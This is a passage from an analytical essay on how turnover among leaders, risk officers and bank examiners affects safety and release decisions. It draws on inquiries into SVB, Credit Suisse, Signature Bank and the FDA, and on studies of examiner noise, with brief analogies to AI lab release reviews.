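The same may hold for leaders. Dowell has seen production managers take over with no overlap with their predecessors, sometimes after a gap of days or weeks. A new manager may have to make the go/no-go decision on bypassing a safeguard before learning what the safeguard is for. After a reorganization at another site, auditors found that several pressure relief valves had missed their required tests. The people who used to do the tests may well have still known how, but everyone who might once have been responsible was sure that the job now belonged to someone else.

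### Yearly rotation in Afghanistan

*What We Need to Learn* (2021), a review of twenty years of reconstruction by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction, described staff rotation as "annual lobotomies". Civilian and military staff often served for a year or less. Their successors made similar mistakes because they lacked their predecessors' experience of local conditions and of what had already failed.

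The inspector general treated personnel policy as one of seven main lessons, so turnover counted as a cause of failure. Other lessons concerned poor strategy, unrealistic timelines and insecurity, and the review could not measure how much the effort would have improved with longer tours. Reconstruction also differs from a launch or a model release because it involves thousands of decisions about unfamiliar places. Local relationships probably matter less to someone who judges test results against a written threshold, so yearly rotation might do less damage to launch and release decisions.

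### Forgetting when nobody leaves

Safety lessons can also fade even when the people who learned them stay. Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015), in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, developed a theory of this from the two shuttle accidents. In their theory, a serious error shifts a company's focus toward safety and away from other aims, such as efficiency or innovation. Over time the error's effect weakens, the other aims regain attention, and the resulting activities lead to new errors.

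They tested the theory on all the pharmaceutical companies that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration between 1997 and 2004, and the results confirmed it. Unlike the accident inquiries, the study covered a whole group of companies rather than starting from a few famous failures. It is evidence that companies cycle between safety and other aims, but the theory attributes this to the fading influence of a serious error, which can happen without anyone leaving.

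How an organization should respond depends on why lessons fade. Longer tenures should help if lessons fade mainly because the people who learned them leave. But if they fade because years without an accident make other goals look more urgent, a risk leader who stays for ten years could gradually relax along with everyone else. Both could happen at once, since the person who keeps bringing up an accident may be someone who lived through it. Separating the two effects would require comparing companies that had similar errors but different rates of turnover.

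*Conceptualizing Organizational Forgetting in a Crisis Context* (Broekema, 2025) lists turnover as one of seven explanations for why organizations forget lessons after a crisis. The other six are restructuring, outside changes that make a lesson less useful, and failures to spread the lesson to the right people, put it into practice, store it or retrieve it. Broekema expects turnover to matter especially in crisis management, because experienced employees hold many of the lessons and much of what they know is tacit. Losing many people in a short period is harder to absorb, and officials who move quickly between posts have less time to build expertise. The article is conceptual and does not estimate how much each explanation contributes.

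The findings of accident inquiries may be particularly easy to lose. Broekema expects the risk of forgetting to be lowest when the same unit learns, stores and uses a lesson, and highest when an outside body, such as an inquiry, draws the lesson, because it must first enter the organization and then reach the people who need it.

BP's history looks more like a failure to spread and act on lessons than a loss of the people who knew them. After a series of incidents at its Grangemouth refinery in Scotland in 2000, the chief executive promised that BP would learn from them, but the U.S. Chemical Safety Board found that the company had not effectively acted on the lessons by the time of the Texas City explosion. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling for BP in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers. Lessons from a refinery may never have reached the people who ran an offshore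 well, so this may not be the case of forgetting that UT Austin's *On Challenger Anniversary We Need to Remember Lessons* (2016) presents it as.

### Organizations that had no accident

Inquiries begin after something has gone wrong, so it is hard to judge from them how dangerous turnover is. Suppose 60 of 100 refineries change managers often, and 10 of the 100 have a major explosion over ten years. If turnover makes no difference, the accident rate will be about 10 percent in both groups. About six of the explosions will then happen at refineries that change managers often, and most inquiry reports will mention those changes.

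If 60 of 100 refineries changed managers often, and nine of the ten that exploded were among them, the explosion rates would be 15 percent for those refineries and 2.5 percent for the other 40. But someone who read only the reports on the ten explosions could not calculate either rate, because they would not know how often managers changed at the 90 refineries that did not explode. None of the studies and inquiries discussed here compares accident rates at plants, mines or nuclear sites by how long their managers had been in post.

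Turnover is also common where nothing fails. NASA (2023) reported that little of the management and leadership structure of 2003 remained twenty years after the Columbia accident. The agency launched a crew toward the moon three years later. Over two decades, an organization will replace most of its leaders whether or not it is safe. The number of changes is therefore hard to interpret without a period to compare it with. The consultants who visited Texas City judged nine managers in about eight years to be unusual, but they offered no comparison figures.

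The comparison also has to count only leadership changes made before the accident. Organizations often replace leaders afterward, as NASA did after Challenger, and counting those replacements would make turnover look more dangerous than it is.

Budget cuts also make the effect of turnover hard to isolate, because they can cause both departures and accidents. The shuttle program's budget lost about 40 percent of its purchasing power in a decade. NASA cut staff, but it also cut mandatory inspection points by more than half and kept to a tight launch schedule for the space station. Fewer inspections could have let more faults through even if every engineer had stayed. At Texas City, a long-serving manager would have faced the same shortage of money for repairs.

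Turnover can still contribute to an accident when a budget cut is the root cause. Suppose a cut drives out an experienced reviewer, and the replacement misses a fault that the reviewer would have caught. Keeping the reviewer would have prevented the accident. Now suppose the cut cancels a repair, the reviewer resigns in protest, and the equipment then fails. Keeping the reviewer would have helped only if they could also have gotten the repair done. An inquiry could truthfully report budget cuts followed by turnover in both cases. O'Connor's resignation from NASA looks more like the resignation in protest.

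Investigators can also underestimate the role of lost knowledge. A fuel storage depot at Buncefield in England exploded in 2005 after a tank overflowed. Kelleher and colleagues blame a safety switch's failure on poor transfer of knowledge from its supplier to the maintenance crews, and note that the official lessons do not specifically mention lost corporate knowledge. They are consultants who help companies retain knowledge, so they have a professional interest in this explanation. But an investigator who establishes only that the switch failed could well miss it.

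The Columbia Accident Investigation Board partly avoided the problem of looking only at failures by comparing NASA with organizations that had strong safety records. One of these, Naval Reactors, had operated for more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Its director serves for at least eight years, which fits the idea that stable leadership helps. But it also routinely rotates key headquarters staff into field posts, so an organization can evidently have frequent movement in some important jobs and still keep a very good record. The program differs from NASA in many other ways, including its training, its independence from schedule pressure and its habit of recording the reason for every technical requirement, so this one comparison cannot show how much of its safety comes from the director's long term.

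## What happens when regulators and bank risk offices lose their leaders?

Bank failures tend to leave more precisely dated records than explosions do. Banks log breaches of their risk limits, and supervisors put their findings in letters, so outsiders can often work out who held a post when a warning arrived.

The dates also help distinguish three problems that people often group together as turnover. When a post is empty, raising objections is nobody's main job. An inexperienced leader has that job but may not recognize the danger. A temporary leader may recognize the danger but lack the standing to make anyone act.

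### Silicon Valley Bank without a risk chief

Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) took deposits mainly from technology and life science companies and put much of the money into long-term securities. It tripled in size between 2019 and 2021. When interest rates rose in 2022, the securities lost value and customers began to withdraw their deposits. They took out about $42 billion on March 9, 2023, and California's bank regulator closed SVB the next day.

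Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. According to the Federal Reserve's *Supervision of SVBFG by Critical Risk Areas*, part of its April 2023 review of the bank's failure, both the supervisors and the bank had concluded that the officer lacked the experience for such a large institution. The chief executive indicated in February that the bank would find a replacement, and the officer left in April. However, Bloomberg Law's *SVB's Lack of Risk Officer Emerges as Focus for Fed, Lawyers* (2023) cites a company filing according to which the officer gave up the role in April but stayed at the company until October. The successor started in December.

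In the meantime a committee of senior risk officers ran the department. The bank had hired people with large-bank experience, but in August supervisors noted that many of the officers were new and "still completing baseline assessments". Meyer reports that the board's risk committee more than doubled its meetings, to 18, but argues that directors cannot substitute for a key executive. In ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023), Rossi, an executive-in-residence at the University of Maryland's business school, remarked that the directors appeared to lack expertise in risk management, which may have made them especially poor substitutes.

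The Federal Reserve's dates show who was in the post as the bank's position got worse.

| Date | What happened | Chief risk officer |
|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | Supervisors found serious weaknesses in the bank's plans for meeting withdrawals | Original officer |
| March 2022 | The bank began to remove hedges that protected its income if interest rates rose | Original officer, whom the chief executive intended to replace |
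| April 2022 | The bank assumed that deposits would stay longer, which made its interest rate risk look smaller | Original officer leaves the role |
| August and September 2022 | The bank's own stress tests showed it $18 billion short over 30 days, and then $23 billion short over 90 days | Nobody |
| October 2022 | The bank changed the tests' assumptions, which cut the 30-day requirement by about $13 billion | Nobody |
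| November 2022 | Managers gave the full board its first substantive report on the loss of deposits | Nobody |

An effective risk chief could probably have done the most good in October, when the bank responded to a failed test partly by making the test easier. Supervisors knew about the change but planned to assess it in their 2023 review. A risk chief could have objected immediately and taken the matter to the board's risk committee.

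But the vacancy doesn't explain how SVB got into trouble. The bank had breached its limits on long-term interest rate risk on and off since 2017, and its risk committee had received reports of the breaches. It also started removing the hedges before the original officer left. The Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary* gives four main causes of the failure, and the vacancy is not one of them: poor management by the bank, supervisors who underestimated its weaknesses, supervisors who acted too slowly, and looser regulation. The Federal Reserve concludes only that an empty risk post removes one layer of internal oversight.

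Federal rules required a bank of SVB's size to have a chief risk officer, so supervisors could have cited the vacancy as a violation. They chose not to because the bank was looking for someone with the right experience. That reason had some merit, since a rushed search might have produced another unqualified officer. But after supervisors found serious governance problems in May 2022, they could have sought an enforcement action with temporary safeguards, such as tighter limits on risk or an outside review. A similar safeguard for a vacancy would be to ban any change that loosens a risk model until the new officer arrives.

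### Lost experience at Credit Suisse

Archegos Capital Management invested the family fortune of Bill Hwang, a former hedge fund manager. Much of its business with Credit Suisse was in swaps, contracts that gave Archegos the gains and losses on shares it didn't own. The bank was supposed to protect itself by collecting enough margin, which is collateral from a client to cover possible losses. When the shares fell in March 2021, Archegos defaulted and Credit Suisse lost about $5.5 billion.

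Credit Suisse's board hired the law firm Paul, Weiss to investigate the bank's losses from Archegos. The resulting *Report on Archegos Capital Management* (2021), based on more than 80 interviews, concluded that risk officers across the bank had become significantly less experienced. Of the 94 managing directors in the risk department in 2019, 37 had left by the end of March 2021, mostly involuntarily. About 80 percent of the new managing directors were promoted internally.

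Prime Services Risk, the unit that set margins for clients like Archegos, had also become less experienced, a process one witness called "juniorization". Its US team barely shrank, from nine people in January 2017 to eight in January 2021, but it went from three vice presidents to one vice president and two junior associates. Most of the people with senior titles lacked the kind of experience that had been normal a few years before.

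In February 2020 the head of the unit died in an accident. The bank replaced him with a sales and marketing manager who had worked there for 20 years but never in a risk role. The new head had looked after Archegos as a client and remained its main contact at the bank while learning his new job mostly from more junior colleagues. He had the full formal authority of the post, so the trouble did not come from a vacancy or a temporary appointment. It is harder to tell whether it came from inexperience or from loyalty to a client he had served for years.

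Several warnings and missed chances followed:

- On September 3, 2020, an employee in the separate credit risk department wrote in an email that Prime Services Risk might no longer be reliable as a first line of defense.
- On September 29, a senior committee discussed Archegos, which was repeatedly breaching its limits. The committee accepted the steps that staff had already agreed on and set no deadline.
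- The credit risk department urged the bank to collect another $1 billion in margin. The new head of Prime Services Risk accepted $500 million.
- On March 8, 2021, the committee learned that Archegos's swap positions had reached $21 billion, about four times those of the next largest client. It agreed to move Archegos to a stricter margin system, again without a deadline. As a fallback, it decided to ask for $250 million if the talks had made no progress by the middle of the following week. The bank never collected this money, and Archegos defaulted later that month.

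The stricter system would have required about $1.3 billion on the first day. Nobody on the committee could later remember where the $250 million figure came from.

According to the Credit Suisse report, the business and risk staff "had all the information necessary" to understand the danger, so the failure can't be explained simply by inexperienced staff not seeing it. The analyst who covered Archegos for the credit risk department and his immediate supervisor did raise concerns, but their seniors failed to act. The head of equities, who had once run Prime Services himself, attended both committee meetings. The junior staff seem to have lacked some know-how and also the authority to resist pressure from the business. A good training course might have supplied the know-how, but it probably would not have given them that authority.

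The low margins also began before the new head took over. In 2019 the business argued for cutting the margin on Archegos's swaps from an average of 20 percent to 7.5 percent, because the swaps then offset some of the risk in its other holdings. Less than a year later they no longer did, but nobody restored the old margins, and by September 2020 the average was 5.9 percent. Overwork may explain this better than a loss of knowledge when the old head died. The unit's analyst for Archegos had worked there since 2015, and the new head knew the client well. But the analyst was responsible for about 100 clients after moving to the unit, up from 15 or 20 in an earlier job.

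Credit Suisse had also been through the default of another fund, Malachite, in March 2020. The bank's auditors found that staff had paid too little attention to limit breaches and had relied on margins that did not adjust to risk. The bank was still fixing these problems when Archegos defaulted a year later.

### Signature Bank's examiners

Supervisors can lose experience too. Signature Bank in New York failed on March 12, 2023, two days after SVB. Its main federal supervisor, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), had a dedicated team of examiners for the bank. *FDIC's Supervision of Signature Bank* (FDIC, 2023) reported that 17 people had served on the team since 2017 and that the team had at least one vacancy 60 percent of the time.

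These numbers may sound worse than they are. If each post in a team of five stood empty only a sixth of the time, and the gaps were independent, the team would have at least one vacancy 60 percent of the time. The number of authorized posts also rose from three to nine, so some of the 17 were additions rather than replacements.

The delays are more telling. The FDIC planned 49 reviews of particular topics at Signature between 2017 and 2021 and canceled or postponed 14 of them, generally because of staff shortages. It dropped or put off a review of the bank's risk models in two separate years. Other reviews ran very late. Examiners were supposed to discuss their results with the bank within 50 to 60 days and send a letter 45 days after that. In November 2021 they started a review of liquidity risk, the risk that the bank couldn't meet withdrawals. The letter went out 262 days later, in July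 2022, eight months before withdrawals brought the bank down.

The team also had trouble replacing its leader. The first examiner-in-charge's five-year contract ended in December 2021. The FDIC advertised the post twice and found no qualified applicants, so it gave the job to a supervisor who kept his existing duties. An experienced examiner took over in September 2022. The annual report on the bank's condition in 2021 came out in December 2022, 347 days after that year ended. The median for comparable reports was 167 days.

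However, the leadership gap cannot explain all of the delay. The reports for 2019 and 2020 were 108 and 171 days slower than the median, and the FDIC issued both before the first leader's contract ended. Five years under the same leader evidently did not make up for vacancies and weak skills among lower-level staff.

The FDIC also made one delay worse through its own procedures. In March 2022 it added experienced examiners to the team reviewing how Signature's board and managers ran the bank. They found fundamental weaknesses and told the managers in May. But FDIC officials in New York held back the formal letter until the overdue annual report for 2021 was out. As a result, the FDIC told the bank in December 2022 that oversight by its board and senior managers was satisfactory, and 41 days later that this oversight needed improvement. The bank's response to the most serious findings was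 due on March 9, 2023. The managers asked for more time, and the bank failed three days after the deadline.

Staff shortages helped delay the annual report, but they did not force anyone to hold back the letter. The FDIC's reviewers noted that adding a short section on later events to the annual report would have given the bank a more consistent message. An organization short of experienced staff can still send their most urgent findings without waiting for other documents to be finished.

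That review is also the best evidence here that inexperience does harm apart from vacancies. FDIC officials thought that the weaknesses had probably existed in earlier years and that previous teams had missed them. More specialists joined in the fall of 2022 and found further problems. The officials were guessing after the bank had failed, and any two groups of examiners might judge a bank differently. But the earlier teams had examined the bank for years, so the number of examiners was probably not the only thing that mattered.

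Vacancies were common elsewhere in the region. Since 2020, an average of 40 percent of the New York office's posts for examining large banks had been empty or filled by temporary staff. At the end of 2022, seven of its 13 dedicated teams were counting on vacant posts for more than a third of their working hours. Because so many teams were short of staff, vacancies alone cannot explain why Signature in particular failed. The FDIC blamed the failure on poor management at the bank, and concluded that its own team had been slower to discover the bank's weaknesses because of vacancies and inadequate skills.

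### A new team with an old rating

At SVB, a change of supervisors brought in a larger and more experienced team, but it still took a long time to act. The bank's growth moved it into the Federal Reserve's category for large banks in 2021, and the planned team grew from about eight people to 20. The Federal Reserve's Office of Inspector General (OIG, 2023) found that the new team got its leader in June 2021 and gradually added other key members until August 2022. SVB's assets had almost doubled in 2021, to about $209 billion.

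Even so, large-bank examiners found problems quickly. The old team had given SVB the highest possible liquidity rating in May 2021. A review with more specialists began that August and produced six findings of weakness by November. But the supervisors were reluctant to lower the bank's ratings so soon after the last ones and put off the decision by six months to gather more evidence. They lowered the ratings in August 2022.

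According to the Federal Reserve, the old rating "set the default view" of SVB as a well-managed firm and made it harder to downgrade. Daniel went wrong because he had not heard Ruth's doubts. SVB's new supervisors had plenty of doubts of their own, but they felt they needed a stronger case to overturn a recent judgment than to make a first one. In effect, the old team's opinion still counted as evidence after that team had left, even though the new team had more experience with large banks.

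Turnover was only part of the reason for the delay. Federal Reserve staff also described pressure from above to reduce the burden on banks and to meet a higher standard of proof. The old team had dropped a planned enforcement action over SVB's technology in 2021, so it might have hesitated just as long if it had stayed.

### Empty posts, novices and stand-ins

After losing its risk chief, SVB left the post empty for eight months while it looked for someone with enough experience. Credit Suisse filled its vacancy with someone who had never worked in risk. A comparison of vacancy rates would make Credit Suisse look better run because it wouldn't account for experience.

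The comparison also shows that longer tenure does not always help. SVB's vacancy began because the bank and its supervisors agreed that the officer was not up to the job. Keeping that officer for another year would have improved the turnover figures but might have done little for the bank.

The duties of a post can also go undone while someone holds it. Credit Suisse's Prime Services had two co-heads, one in New York and one in London, and neither believed he was responsible for swaps with US clients such as Archegos. Both received weekly reports that covered Archegos, but both said after the default that they had not been particularly familiar with it. Their regular meeting on risk had lapsed in the year before the default. Turnover figures would not have shown this gap in supervision, because nobody had left.

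The evidence is weakest on whether temporary holders of a post lack authority. The team examining Signature relied heavily on temporary staff, but FDIC officials' complaints were about knowledge. They said it took at least six months to get to know a large bank, and permanent examiners had to spend scarce time teaching people who would soon leave. To attract better candidates, the FDIC sometimes advertised posts as temporary with a chance of becoming permanent, which generally increased turnover. None of this shows whether bankers took temporary examiners less seriously.

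SVB's original risk officer may be a closer example. From February to April 2022, the officer remained in the post while the chief executive intended to find a replacement, and the bank began to remove its hedges during that period. If colleagues knew about the planned replacement, they would probably have given little weight to an objection from the officer. But this is speculation, and an officer without the necessary experience might not have objected anyway.

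An AI lab that loses its head of preparedness shortly before a release would face much the same choice as a bank between a long search, a quick appointment and a committee of people with other jobs. This is an inference from banking. A lab can usually postpone the release until someone qualified is in the post, whereas SVB could not stop interest rates from rising while it looked for a risk chief. The delay may, however, lose the lab ground to competitors.

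## Does a new decision-maker make different go/no-go calls?

Silicon Valley Bank's new supervisors found serious weaknesses within months of the old team giving the bank the top rating for liquidity. But the new team was also larger and had more specialists. To learn whether replacing one qualified person with another changes decisions, researchers need many cases where the person changes and little else does.

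Routine bank examinations in the United States are a close parallel. According to one estimate, a healthy bank has about a 4 percent chance at each examination of getting an unsatisfactory rating purely because of who examines it. This can happen even if the examiner is not new to the job and has not forgotten anything.

### Noise and bias

Noise is unwanted variation between judgments that should be the same. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who wrote the 2021 book *Noise* with Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, gave its central equation in an interview with Nesterak, in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’*:

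mean squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is how much the errors vary around that average. Suppose four reviewers should all block a model's release at a test score of 60. If two of them block at 57 and two at 63, their average error is zero, but each is 3 points off, so the mean squared error is 9. If all four block at 57, there is no noise, but the 3-point bias also gives a mean squared error of 9.

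These two groups are equally inaccurate by the equation's measure. A lab that fears a dangerous release more than a delay would probably prefer the second group, because it is never too lenient.

An average can look right even when individual decisions are noisy. Econlib gives the example of a lender that approves the right share of applicants but accepts some bad ones and rejects some good ones. Similarly, a release committee could block a sensible number of models over the years but still block the wrong ones.

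Kahneman recommended a noise audit, in which people who do the same job separately judge the same realistic cases. Nobody needs to know the right answers, because the audit measures only how far the judgments differ. At one insurance company, executives expected their underwriters to differ by about 10 percent, but the audit found 55 percent.

The book divides noise into three types, which strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* defines. The examples here are invented.

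- Level noise is variation in people's average responses. One reviewer blocks more models than another across the board.
- Pattern noise is variation in how people respond to particular cases. Two reviewers block equally often, but one worries most about cyberattacks and the other about biological weapons.
- Occasion noise is variation within one person. A reviewer approves on Tuesday what they would have blocked on Friday.

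When a new person takes over a post, level and pattern noise become visible, while occasion noise is present whether or not anyone leaves. If one person holds a post for ten years, their decisions may look consistent, but that could be because nobody else has judged the same cases. How strict they are becomes visible only when a successor decides differently.

Turnover therefore does not necessarily make the average decision worse. If everyone who holds the post comes from the same pool and is equally well informed, the expected error of any one decision is the same whether the post changes hands every year or every ten years. But frequent changes make the errors less alike from one decision to the next, which can matter a great deal.

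### How often two holders would disagree

A simple example, not an estimate for any real organization, shows when a new decision-maker is likely to make a different decision. The written threshold is a score of 60, and more dangerous models score higher. Each decision-maker has a private line, the score at which they would actually block a release. These lines follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) centered on 60 with a standard deviation of 3 points, so about two thirds fall between 57 and 63. A new decision-maker's line does not depend on their predecessor's.

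Let p be the chance that a holder blocks a particular model. Two successive holders disagree if the first would block it and the second would approve it, which has probability p(1 − p), or the other way round, which has the same probability. Adding the two gives:

chance of disagreement = 2p(1 − p)

| Model's score | Distance from the threshold | Chance that a holder blocks | Chance that two holders disagree |
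|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | None | 50% | 50% |
| 63 | One standard deviation above | 84% | 27% |
| 66 | Two standard deviations above | 98% | 4% |

The chances of disagreement are the same at 57 and 54, where most decision-makers would approve. A change of decision-maker therefore matters most in close cases. If a new decision-maker agrees with the old one on ten easy cases, the organization has learned little about how the new one will decide a hard case.

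Suppose a lab tests five models in a row and each scores 63, so the written policy requires it to block all of them. If one person decides all five cases, there is a 16 percent chance that their personal cutoff is above 63, in which case the lab releases all five models. If five different people decide, there is a 58 percent chance that the lab releases at least one. On average, the lab wrongly releases about 0.8 models in both cases.

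If a single release could cause a catastrophe, the lab is worse off with five reviewers than with one. If the harm adds up from release to release, the number of reviewers makes no difference on average. Frequent changes of reviewer also give a product team a reason to withdraw a blocked model and try again under the next one.

The model assumes that the two holders' lines are independent, but they probably won't be if the old holder explains past decisions to the new one during a handover. With a correlation of 0.5 between the lines, the chance of disagreement at a score of 60 falls from 50 to 33 percent, and with a correlation of 0.9 it falls to 14 percent. Training every holder on the same past cases could also narrow the spread of their lines. Halving the standard deviation to 1.5 points cuts disagreement at 63 from 27 to 4 percent, but at exactly 60 two independent holders still disagree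 half the time.

The model also assumes that both holders see the same evidence, but Ruth and Daniel did not. Both accepted 60 as the limit, but Ruth would have read the reported 57 as 62 because she knew about the faulty grader. A handover could have removed that disagreement without changing how cautious either of them was.

However, a handover can increase agreement without improving decisions. If the old holder's line is too lenient and the new holder copies it, both will make the same wrong calls. In Kahneman's equation, the handover has reduced noise but left the bias unchanged. A handover would also do little to reduce occasion noise, which the model leaves out.

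### The same bank under two agencies

Since the mid-1990s, state and federal supervisors have taken turns examining many state-chartered banks, every 12 or 18 months depending on the bank's size. Congress wanted to spare banks two examinations in one year. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) uses this rotation to compare how the two agencies rated the same bank in examinations between 1996 and 2010. Because the schedule determined whose turn it was, federal supervisors were no more likely than state supervisors to examine a bank in a bad year.

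Examiners rate a bank's capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, and give it an overall rating. These "CAMELS" ratings run from 1, the best, to 5. A bank rated 3 or worse faces much stricter supervision, so the boundary between 2 and 3 works somewhat like a go/no-go threshold.

Federal supervisors made 62 percent of all downgrades and 69 percent of downgrades to 3 or worse. State supervisors made 55 percent of the upgrades. Switching from a state to a federal supervisor worsened a bank's rating by about a third of the standard deviation of that bank's ratings over time. The gap was largest for the management component, which probably leaves the most room for judgment.

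Average ratings repeatedly worsened under federal supervisors and partly recovered under state ones. Banks also responded, reporting more capital, lower profits and more bad loans in federal periods. Agarwal and colleagues interpret this as federal supervisors making banks deal with problems, which could include reporting losses sooner than they otherwise would have.

State and federal examiners jointly visit larger banks outside the Federal Reserve System, although one agency leads in setting the rating. The results did not change when the researchers left these banks out.

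Lost knowledge probably doesn't explain the gap, because the agencies had arrangements to share their results. Agarwal and colleagues found that state supervisors were more lenient where local unemployment was higher and where their agencies had less money and fewer skilled staff. They found no support for the idea that supervisors were lenient because they hoped to get jobs at the banks.

The tougher agency may have been more accurate. States with a larger gap between the two agencies had more bank failures, and a bank with a larger gap was more likely to fail later. But a weak local economy could both make state supervisors lenient and cause banks to fail, so the comparison between states is not conclusive.

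Because the gap was predictable, it looks more like a bias in one or both agencies than random differences between individuals. An AI lab that moved its release decisions from a safety team to a product team could see a similar shift, because the two teams would have different incentives. This is an inference from banking, but if it is right, a thorough handover would do little to prevent the shift.

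### The same rules under different examiners

Examiners can also differ within one agency. In *Noisy Experts?*, Agarwal, Morais and colleagues (2024) studied 13,020 examinations by 2,272 lead examiners between 1998 and early 2020. Agencies rotate examiners among the banks in a region, so over time no examiner should get systematically worse banks than their colleagues. As expected, the researchers found that tougher examiners did not get banks with weaker finances or banks whose existing loans later did worse.

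The researchers measured each examiner's toughness in three steps:

1. They predicted each bank's overall rating from its financial figures, its state and the date.
2. They subtracted the prediction from the actual rating. A positive difference means that the examiner was tougher than expected.
3. They averaged these differences over all of an examiner's examinations and corrected for the small number of examinations per person, which was about six.

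The standard deviation between examiners, a measure of level noise, was 0.135 points on a scale from 1 to 5. Most banks get a 1 or a 2, and the standard deviation of all ratings was only 0.66, so the variation between examiners is larger than it may seem.

In the model of private lines, the effect of a 0.135-point spread among examiners depends on how close a bank is to the cutoff. Suppose examiners judge banks on a continuous scale and give a 3 when their judgment is 2.5 or higher. If their average judgment of a bank is 2.4, two randomly chosen examiners would disagree about whether it passes roughly 35 percent of the time. If the average is 2.2, that falls to about 3 percent. These figures include only level noise, so the real ones could be higher.

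Using a simulation based on the actual ratings, the researchers estimated that a bank that deserves a 2 has a 4.2 percent chance per examination of getting a 3 or worse because of the examiner, and a 5 percent chance of getting a 1, which means less supervision than it needs. These errors do not cancel out, because unnecessary restrictions on one bank do not protect the customers of another that needed closer supervision.

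The federal examiners in this study were on average 0.07 points tougher than the state examiners, but individual toughness varied as much within each group as across the whole sample. If the groups were of equal size, the 0.07 gap would explain only about 5 percent of the variance between examiners. Knowing who an examiner is therefore helps much more in predicting their toughness than knowing which agency they work for.

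A single examiner is still hard to judge from a handful of cases. If an examiner's other ratings were one point tougher than predicted, the current rating was only 0.19 points tougher. An organization with one release reviewer and two or three decisions a year would find it very hard to tell from those decisions alone whether a new reviewer is stricter than the last.

Part of the disagreement came from examiners weighting the components differently. On average, management quality accounted for about half of the overall rating. For example, two examiners might both rate a bank's capital 1 and its management 3, and consider nothing else. The one who gives management half the weight arrives at an overall rating of 2, so the bank passes. The one who gives it 80 percent arrives at 2.6, which rounds up to 3, so the bank fails.

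This resembles pattern noise, because the two examiners would agree on a bank whose capital and management were equally good. It also suggests that decision records have a limit, since a successor who reads "capital strong, management weak, overall satisfactory" learns what the last examiner concluded but not how much weight they gave to each part.

The researchers never saw two examiners from the same agency rate one bank at the same time, so they had to infer disagreement from the rotation. A later version of the study includes a more direct test. According to Repullo (2025), in *Comments by Rafael Repullo on Weighted Noise*, state and federal examiners rated a smaller set of banks at the same time in separate reports and disagreed in 28 percent of cases. The similarity to the 27 percent in the table above is a coincidence, because the 28 percent covers banks at various distances from a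 threshold, counts any difference in rating as disagreement, and compares examiners from different agencies.

### How long one examiner's judgment lasts

A tough examiner affects a bank long after the next examiner arrives. *Noisy Experts?* estimates that if a bank's rating is one point worse only because of the examiner, its main capital ratio rises by about 1.8 percentage points within a year, or 24 percent of the typical bank's ratio. Its loan growth falls by almost 10 percentage points. The effects are about the same size two and three years later, though those estimates are less precise. A tough examiner may also give managers stricter advice, and the study cannot separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the rating.

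Banks also seemed to prepare for unpredictable examiners. In states where ratings had recently strayed further from what the financial figures predicted, banks held somewhat more capital and increased their lending more slowly. Repullo points out that noise may therefore encourage prudence. An AI developer that did not know who would review its next model might similarly leave a larger safety margin, but it might also time its submission to get a lenient reviewer. Banks have less freedom to do that because their examinations largely follow a schedule.

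Both studies show that decisions depend on who makes them, but neither compares new examiners with experienced ones, so they don't show whether people decide worse in their first year. In the study of individuals, the toughness of a bank's current examiner was unrelated to that of its previous examiner. The model of private lines assumes this independence, but here it results from how agencies assign examiners and isn't evidence about whether an examiner can learn from a predecessor.

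### What personal judgment adds

An agency could remove almost all of this noise by letting a formula set the ratings, but it would lose useful information from examiners. Their ratings predicted later trouble better than a simple model based only on the banks' financial figures. The part of a rating that the figures could not explain also predicted whether existing loans would get worse, so examiners were noticing real problems that the figures did not yet show.

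Silicon Valley Bank, for example, had an unsatisfactory overall rating of 3 before it failed. Examiners had rated its management a 3 and the other five components a 2, so a formula that weighted all six equally would have passed the bank.

Agarwal and colleagues recommend keeping personal judgment but limiting it. Examiners whose ratings differed most from the predicted ones were no better at forecasting trouble than other examiners. A fixed set of weights for the six components predicted changes in loan performance better than the overall ratings examiners gave. The revised version, *Weighted Noise* (Agarwal, Morais and colleagues, 2024), also tested machine-learning models, which outperformed the examiners at narrow forecasting tasks but did not reproduce their overall assessments.

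Repullo doubts that the researchers can fully separate noise from useful information, because an examiner's impression of a bank's managers is itself an uncertain signal. He also thinks they should tone down the claim that the most independent examiners add only noise, since it rests on a marginally significant difference. His objections apply less to the finding that some examiners are consistently tougher than others. If rotation gives all examiners similar banks, worse managers alone cannot explain why one examiner is always tough.

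In June 2026, federal regulators proposed giving measurable financial figures more weight in CAMELS ratings and subjective risks less. In *Examiners Will Dial Back on Management in Ratings Revamp*, Alix (2026) reports a worry that this could leave banks less able to respond to surprises, such as a chief executive's sudden departure. The change would probably make ratings depend less on the examiner. But applied to Silicon Valley Bank, the new weights might have hidden the one component its examiners rated unsatisfactory.

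### New leaders at the Food and Drug Administration

Governments often choose agency leaders for their views, whereas bank examiners are assigned on a schedule unrelated to theirs. A model that treats each decision-maker's private line between go and no-go as random therefore fits agency leaders badly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale, has had many leadership changes since early 2025. Its Center for Drug Evaluation and Research handles most drugs, and the Center for Biologics Evaluation and Research handles vaccines, gene therapies and other biological products.

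*Top FDA gene and cell therapy regulator to step down* (Gardner, 2026) and *US names acting FDA drug, vaccine chiefs to permanent posts* (Reuters, 2026) describe the changes that followed in the summer of 2026.

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| By June 30, 2026 | Commissioner Marty Makary and biologics head Vinay Prasad had resigned, and Tracy Beth Høeg had been fired |
| June 30, 2026 | The FDA confirmed that Vijay Kumar would step down as acting head of gene and cell therapy reviews. Karim Mikhail, the acting biologics head, took on that job too |
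| August 2026 | President Trump named Heidi Overton, a White House policy aide, to lead the agency |
| September 8, 2026 | Michael Davis and Mikhail, the acting heads of the drug and biologics centers, became permanent |

An FDA spokesperson said Mikhail would cover the gene therapy post "to ensure absolute regulatory continuity" while the agency looked for a successor. The arrangement avoided a vacancy, and Kumar stayed at the FDA, so colleagues could still ask Kumar about earlier reviews. But Mikhail now ran both the office that reviewed gene therapies and the center above it. If the heads of the office and the center usually check each other's judgment, that check disappears when one person holds both posts.

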